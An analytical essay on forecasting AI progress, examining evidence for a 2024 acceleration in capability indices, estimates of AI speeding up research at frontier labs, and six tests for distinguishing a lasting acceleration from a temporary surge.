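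Greenblatt traced one mistake to software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected AI's time horizon on these to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seemed to be around 20 times as long, and perhaps more than 100. An AI system can write its own tests for such work and keep correcting its mistakes until the tests pass. He still thought AI had poor judgement in many other areas and was improving more slowly there.

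Greenblatt's next error was about how much AI was speeding up research. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he estimated that at the start of April AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive. He thought overall progress was only "more like 1.15x or 1.2x" as fast, because it doesn't depend on engineering alone. METR's central estimates for October imply a speed-up of 1.7. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and regards METR's findings as a big update towards expecting superintelligence within one to two years.

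He may have conceded slightly too much. His April estimate and METR's finding are six months apart, and AI improved a great deal in between. The low end of METR's range also implies an AI contribution of only about 1.2, close to his figure. Toby Ord's estimate is low too. Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump, and without that jump Ord puts the overall pace at about 1.4 times. But METR says the evidence it could not publish made it take the doubled pace more seriously.

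The AI Futures forecasters, who had published new forecasts less than three months before METR's report, were surprised too. Even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November was below 4 per cent. If METR is right, forecasters known for expecting fast progress badly underestimated it within a few months.

### How older technology forecasts turned out

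Researchers have scored some forecasts that looked decades ahead. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge whether each had happened in time. Fewer than half had. The share was about 80 per cent in computing and communications but below half in every other field. Kahn and Wiener were therefore overconfident in general, but "very likely" was a fair description of their forecasts about computing and communications.

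Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) did a similar assessment of 1990s forecasts about the military technology of 2020. Their expert assessors rated the forecasts as quite accurate overall. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did significantly better than those about physical effects, such as new weapons. Both studies rely on judges to decide whether loosely worded predictions came true, and neither shows that forecasters can predict the year of a particular breakthrough.

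Forecasts of human-level AI have a much worse record. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions that gave a date. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whether the forecaster was writing in the 1960s or the 2000s. None of the predictions whose dates had already passed had come true. Forecasters apparently tended to choose dates that were close enough to be interesting but far enough away that they would not soon be proved wrong.

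Recent forecasts have moved the expected date of AGI closer rather than keeping it 20 years away. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that the Metaculus median moved from about 2070 to 2033 between 2020 and 2026. A constant 20-year forecast would have moved six years later over the same period. The shift shows that forecasters are responding to something new, but they may be responding too strongly, and the new dates have not yet been tested.

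### What a good record can show

Forecasters can avoid a bad record by being vague. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the annual *State of AI Report*, which makes predictions for the next 12 months and grades the previous set. Jason Lee reports that two of its ten predictions from 2025 came true, five were partly right and three failed. The success rate is 20 per cent if only full successes count, 45 per cent if partial ones count as half, and 70 per cent if they count in full. The last prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027", but the term is not defined, so in a year's time supporters and critics of the prediction could grade it in opposite ways using the same evidence.

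Agreement among forecasters can also be weaker evidence than it looks. After METR's report, Lifland's group, Greenblatt, his colleague Buck Shlegeris and Tom Davidson of Forethought all moved their dates earlier or raised the odds of an early arrival. If METR overestimated the acceleration, they will all be wrong together. They also read each other's work and use some of the same models. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) regards the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power.

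Questions about the same year have a similar weakness. If one unexpectedly good training method raises scores in mathematics, coding and science at once, a cautious forecaster will miss all three for the same reason. For n questions whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the number of truly independent tests is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 between them count as fewer than two independent questions. The many underestimates from 2025 and 2026 may therefore amount to little more than one mistake, failing to expect the faster trend to continue.

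Forecasting accurately over one year is also a different skill from forecasting accurately over ten. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula for technology costs, when the trend is estimated from three yearly changes, random shocks account for about three-quarters of the expected squared error in a one-year forecast. In a ten-year forecast, about three-quarters comes from error in the estimated trend. The formula also assumes a single underlying trend, an assumption that would fail if there were a plateau or an intelligence explosion.

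Two people can therefore earn the same score now and disagree completely about 2036. If one expects time horizons to double every four months until 2036, and the other expects the same growth until 2029 and then a plateau, their forecasts for 2027 and 2028 will be identical, and so will their scores. The 2022 tournament provides some evidence of this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute later found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on questions that had been settled and their views on the risk of human extinction. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied political experts for about twenty years, found that their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years ahead.

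A good one-year record shows that a forecaster knows what current systems can do and has judged the recent trend correctly, which are good reasons to trust that person more about the next year or two. It gives much less reason to trust them about 2036, when the answer will depend on money, chips and research methods that forecasters have not yet been tested on. The AI Futures dates are now close enough that we can judge them by their forecasters' short-term skill, and those forecasters missed the size of the latest speed-up by a wide margin when predicting only three months ahead. The expert panel's date of 2050 is so distant that the panel members' recent errors don't show whether 2050 is too late.

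## Telling a lasting acceleration from a temporary surge

Two forecasters can have the same short-term record and still disagree about the long run. To judge before 2036 which of them is right, researchers have to work out whether the pace of progress really changed and whether the cause of the change can continue.

The ECI is the best public record for this purpose because it outlasts single benchmarks, which Epoch AI notes tend to become too easy within one to three years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5 scores 150.

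### The break in April 2024

*AI capabilities progress has sped up* tests whether the index's growth rate changed. Epoch AI scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It fitted a straight line to the record scores, then a line with one bend. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

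Searching the data for the date of a break exaggerates the break. Even if progress had been perfectly steady, random errors would make some periods look slow and others fast, and the search would pick the date where the contrast happened to be greatest. If researchers accept a break only when luck would produce one that large at most 5 per cent of the time, their chance of finding a false break is 5 per cent for a single date fixed in advance. If they can choose among three unrelated dates, the chance is 14 per cent, and with ten it is 40 per cent. Neighbouring dates give almost the same fit, so searching 5,000 dates is equivalent to searching only a few unrelated ones, but the chance of a false break is still above 5 per cent.

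A line with a bend also fits any data at least as well as a straight one. Epoch AI allowed for this with two standard measures, AIC and BIC, which penalise a model for each adjustable number. Lower scores are better. The straight line has two adjustable numbers and the bent line has four. The bent line scored 5.2 lower on AIC and 3.4 lower on BIC. But both scores count the break date as only one number, which may be too lenient after such a wide search. If the date counted as three, the bent line's advantage on AIC would shrink to 1.2 and the straight line would score better on BIC.

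Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the record scores. The bent line did better on AIC in 90 per cent of them and on BIC in about 80 per cent. The 90 per cent ranges were 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. So there probably was a speed-up, but its size and timing are uncertain.

The best check uses scores that did not exist when the researchers chose the date. The record at the end of 2025 was 154, set by Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. From there, the slower rate leads to about 161 by 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and the faster rate to about 166. Astra scored 166, according to Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 167 in another edition of the index. Differences of a point or two between editions mean little, because Epoch AI re-estimates the scores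 as results come in.

The faster rate continued for at least nine months after the data that revealed it. Epoch AI puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and the rise from GPT-5 to Astra works out to about 16 a year. There was no sign of a second break in the trend by late October, when Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Google's Gemini 4 Argon just behind them at 166.

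### A jump or a faster rate

A new method can raise capability once, or it can make capability grow faster. Suppose a capability index has been growing by 15 points a year. In case A, a new method adds 8 points at once, and growth then continues at 15 points a year. In case B, the method doubles the growth rate to 30 points a year.

| Months after the change | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
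| Points gained, case A | 11.8 | 15.5 | 19.3 | 23 | 38 |
| Points gained, case B | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 | 30 | 60 |
| Average yearly rate so far, case A | 47 | 31 | 26 | 23 | 19 |
| Average yearly rate so far, case B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

After six months, cases A and B are half a point apart. Epoch AI's 90 per cent ranges for the leading models of late 2025 extend roughly two to five points either side of the score, so nobody could tell the two cases apart. After twelve months the gap is seven points, which is just large enough to notice. Case A is ahead for the first six months, so a spectacular launch is poor evidence that the rate has changed.

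The average rate since the change is more helpful. In case A it starts very high and falls back towards 15, so estimates of the speed-up should shrink as new models come out. Estimates for Anthropic have grown instead. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company put its speed-up at 1.5 or more in September. Anthropic published a figure of 1.7 with Haiku 5.5, and METR estimated 1.9 in November. This growth is only weak evidence against a single jump, because the estimates did not cover the same models. METR also measures the faster rate from October 2025, so it had only about a year of data. If it chose that month because scores rose afterwards, 1.9 is probably too high.

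A jump in capability and a faster rate of improvement can also occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

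On three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted the results nearly as well, so we cannot tell from the data whether the rate rose once in 2024 or has been rising ever since. In its work on combining benchmarks, Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break.

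### Whether reinforcement learning gave a one-time boost

Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that this method caused the speed-up of 2024 and 2025, and that its effect will fade once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of training compute.

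While reinforcement learning was small, companies could expand it greatly with little increase in their total training compute. Suppose it uses 1 per cent as much compute as the main training. Making it ten times as large raises the total by only 9 per cent. The next tenfold increase, to the same size as the main training, raises the total by 82 per cent. The one after that multiplies the total by 5.5. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total training compute.

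Some companies may have reached this point in 2025. Notes in Epoch AI's data put reinforcement learning at about 10 per cent of the main training compute for OpenAI's o3, released that April. A slide xAI showed at Grok 4's July launch implied about 100 per cent, though Epoch AI thinks the true figure was lower.

One commenter thought the slowdown that the post forecasts for 2026 or 2027 had already begun, because the 80 per cent time horizon had risen quickly up to o3 and then returned to its earlier slope at a higher level, as in case A. Mythos Preview did not fit that pattern, since its 80 per cent horizon was about four hours, compared with about one hour for Opus 4.6 two months earlier.

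The ECI had not slowed by September either. If its growth had fallen back to 8.3 points a year after November 2025, Astra would have scored about five points less than it did, slightly more than the usual error. But if the boost had ended in June 2026, Astra would have scored only about two points less, a difference too small to detect.

Reinforcement learning may no longer be driving the steady growth, because companies also trained larger models, let them compute for longer before answering, and used AI in their research. Toby Ord, whom the post cites, thinks longer computation has been the main source of recent gains. That boost would fade too, because customers will pay for only so much computation per answer. The argument therefore identifies a real limit, but its forecast has until the end of 2027 to come true, and other methods may make up for the loss.

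### Todd's review in the spring of 2026

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out about two months apart, and many people in the industry felt that progress was speeding up again. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd examined the evidence at the time and concluded it was too early to tell.

On Anthropic's own index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two. Outside estimates on the ECI scale put it roughly on the existing trend. A commenter pointed out that both results came from Anthropic's data, which Ramez Naam had converted to compare Mythos with OpenAI's and Google's models. Much of the apparent conflict therefore arose because Mythos was far ahead of the trend set by Anthropic's earlier models, but not far ahead of the industry's.

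Todd considered four explanations. Mythos might be a fluke, or a sign that Anthropic had caught up after lagging. Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use and was perhaps five times as large. AI might be learning general skills of planning and correcting errors, which would make each further increase in task length easier. Or AI might already be speeding up Anthropic's research enough to start a feedback loop.

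He found the first two most plausible. He doubted the feedback loop because Greenblatt's estimate from that spring implied that AI sped up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2. A commenter objected to the idea about general skills, arguing that being able to finish a project of several weeks does not make a junior programmer ready to lead one that takes years.

Todd also listed five things to watch over the following three months, so readers can check his review against later events.

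He expected an 80 per cent time horizon of about six hours if Mythos represented six months of progress. It was about four hours, which was still a much faster rise from Opus 4.6 than one doubling every four months. He also asked whether the next one or two major models would be above the ECI trend. In September, the best ECI score was still on trend.

The third item was whether Anthropic's revenue growth would slow to OpenAI's rate once Anthropic caught up. It apparently did not slow that much, since by the summer Anthropic's reported revenue was well ahead of OpenAI's. The fourth was a better estimate of how much AI speeds up research, which METR supplied in November.

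The last indicator was the price of renting AI chips, which had risen 30 per cent in four months after years of falling by about 30 per cent a year. Todd reasons that if AI can do valuable work, companies will pay more for the chips that run it. But prices also rise when demand temporarily exceeds supply, so this indicator is little help in judging how long the demand will last.

### Six tests

After Todd's review, the industry as a whole stayed on trend, while Anthropic moved ahead of its own trend. Six tests help interpret such a pattern. They apply to both the 2024 speed-up and a possible second one since late 2025.

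A lasting acceleration should raise the best score that any company achieves. If one company's scores climb while the overall record rises at its old pace, that company is probably catching up. The 2024 speed-up passes this test because Epoch AI measured it on record scores from all companies. A second speed-up fails the test on models released up to October 2026. Anthropic's unreleased models could change that if they, or their successors, put the public record well above its trend.

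For an acceleration to last, progress also has to grow faster than its inputs. If it speeds up only because companies raise their spending faster, it will slow down when spending growth slows. *METR Time Horizons* cites a finding that training compute and time horizons both used to grow three- to fourfold a year. From 2024, horizons grew about tenfold a year, without faster growth in compute. But training compute is only one input. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning and more computation per answer arrived within the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate. Anthropic's case is also unclear, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not a contribution from more staff or experiments.

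Companies train their models on the kinds of task that benchmarks measure. A general acceleration should also appear in tasks that companies did not target, while a narrow one would stay mostly in mathematics and coding. In WeirdML, the fourth measure in Epoch AI's comparison, models get five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools. The results fitted a single straight line, with no acceleration. However, they include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which is too little to detect a modest change.

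Epoch AI has also tested AI on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Their successors led the ECI in November, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither did the work to the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

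These results show how far AI falls short, but not whether its progress is accelerating. However, Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 per cent of games at the basic difficulty. With one fast improvement and one flat trend, the result of this test is unclear.

A real acceleration, unlike an artefact of the analysis, should still appear with a different index, set of models or type of curve. The 2024 speed-up passes this test because it appears on three measures, and Epoch AI reached the same conclusion with four ways of selecting the data. The measures agree less well on its date and size. On METR's tasks, the break came in October 2024 and the rate rose by 40 per cent, while on the ECI it came in April and the rate rose by roughly 90 per cent.

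The estimated size of Anthropic's speed-up depends heavily on the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) puts the lowest estimate at 1.1, which would hardly be noticeable. The choice of benchmarks also matters. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software, where Fable 5.1 scored 167, so an index with more software benchmarks would measure the frontier differently.

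If the acceleration is lasting, the cost of a given result should fall as companies find better methods. If higher scores instead require ever more computation per task, companies are buying the gains and will eventually reach a price that customers refuse to pay. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, leads an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis with a score of 65. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that it needed an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. At the next lower setting, it scores 62, tied with its rivals, according to Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

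The price per unit of text can hide this cost. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced lower prices than the previous version's, but on the index, Fable 5.2 produced almost four times as much text as the typical model.

Slightly lower scores have nevertheless become much cheaper to reach. GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1's score at about 40 per cent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Both periods pass this test, since the computation needed for a fixed result was also falling in earlier years. But costs also fall when progress is steady, so the test shows only that companies are not getting all their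 gains from more computation.

Finally, if an acceleration is lasting, forecasts that assumed it would continue should come true. The forecasts must be written down beforehand, because an explanation found afterwards can fit almost any data. The faster rate since 2024 passes this test. The rate Epoch AI estimated from data up to 2025 correctly implied Astra's score, and forecasters who expected a return towards the older pace were mostly too low.

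The important forecasts for a second speed-up are not yet due. The record on Epoch AI's index is Astra's 167. At the rate since 2024, it would reach about 182 by September 2027. It would reach about 197 at twice that rate, and about 175 at the rate before 2024. These values are far enough apart to tell which rate held, unless companies keep their best models private or governments slow them down.

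| Test | Faster rate since 2024 | Second speed-up since late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The best score of any company rises faster | Pass | Fail (released models, to October 2026) |
| Progress outruns the growth of inputs | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gains appear in work not chosen as a benchmark | Unclear | Unclear |
| The faster rate survives a change of method | Pass | Unclear |
| The cost of a given result falls | Pass | Pass |
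| Forecasts written beforehand come true | Pass | Unclear |

The tests differ in strength, so counting the passes would be misleading. The unclear result on inputs matters most for the years ahead. The rate since 2024 is real on the measures Epoch AI used, but if it depends on rapidly growing computation, it will last only as long as companies can pay for that growth.

### Signals that mainly follow expectations

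The table omits some widely quoted signals because they mostly reflect what people expect. A share price can double on news of a research breakthrough that later proves false. Headlines tend to follow launches and accidents. In November 2024, news outlets ran headlines saying that AI had hit a wall, seven months after the date Epoch AI later identified as the start of faster progress.

Staff polls come from people who use the newest models every day, but they record impressions. Todd describes an Anthropic survey of 18 researchers about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave even odds that it could do so after three months of work on the tools around it, though nobody had thought this possible for Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers further with the researchers. A poll could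 still be useful if the company asked the same people the same question every few months and compared their answers with the work they had finished.

Revenue is firmer evidence because customers have to pay. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark, but it can appear to show an acceleration that has not happened. He calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate could rise as Anthropic's share of the total grew, even if neither company was growing faster than before.

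Suppose one company starts with revenue of 4 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The combined growth rate rises only because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year.
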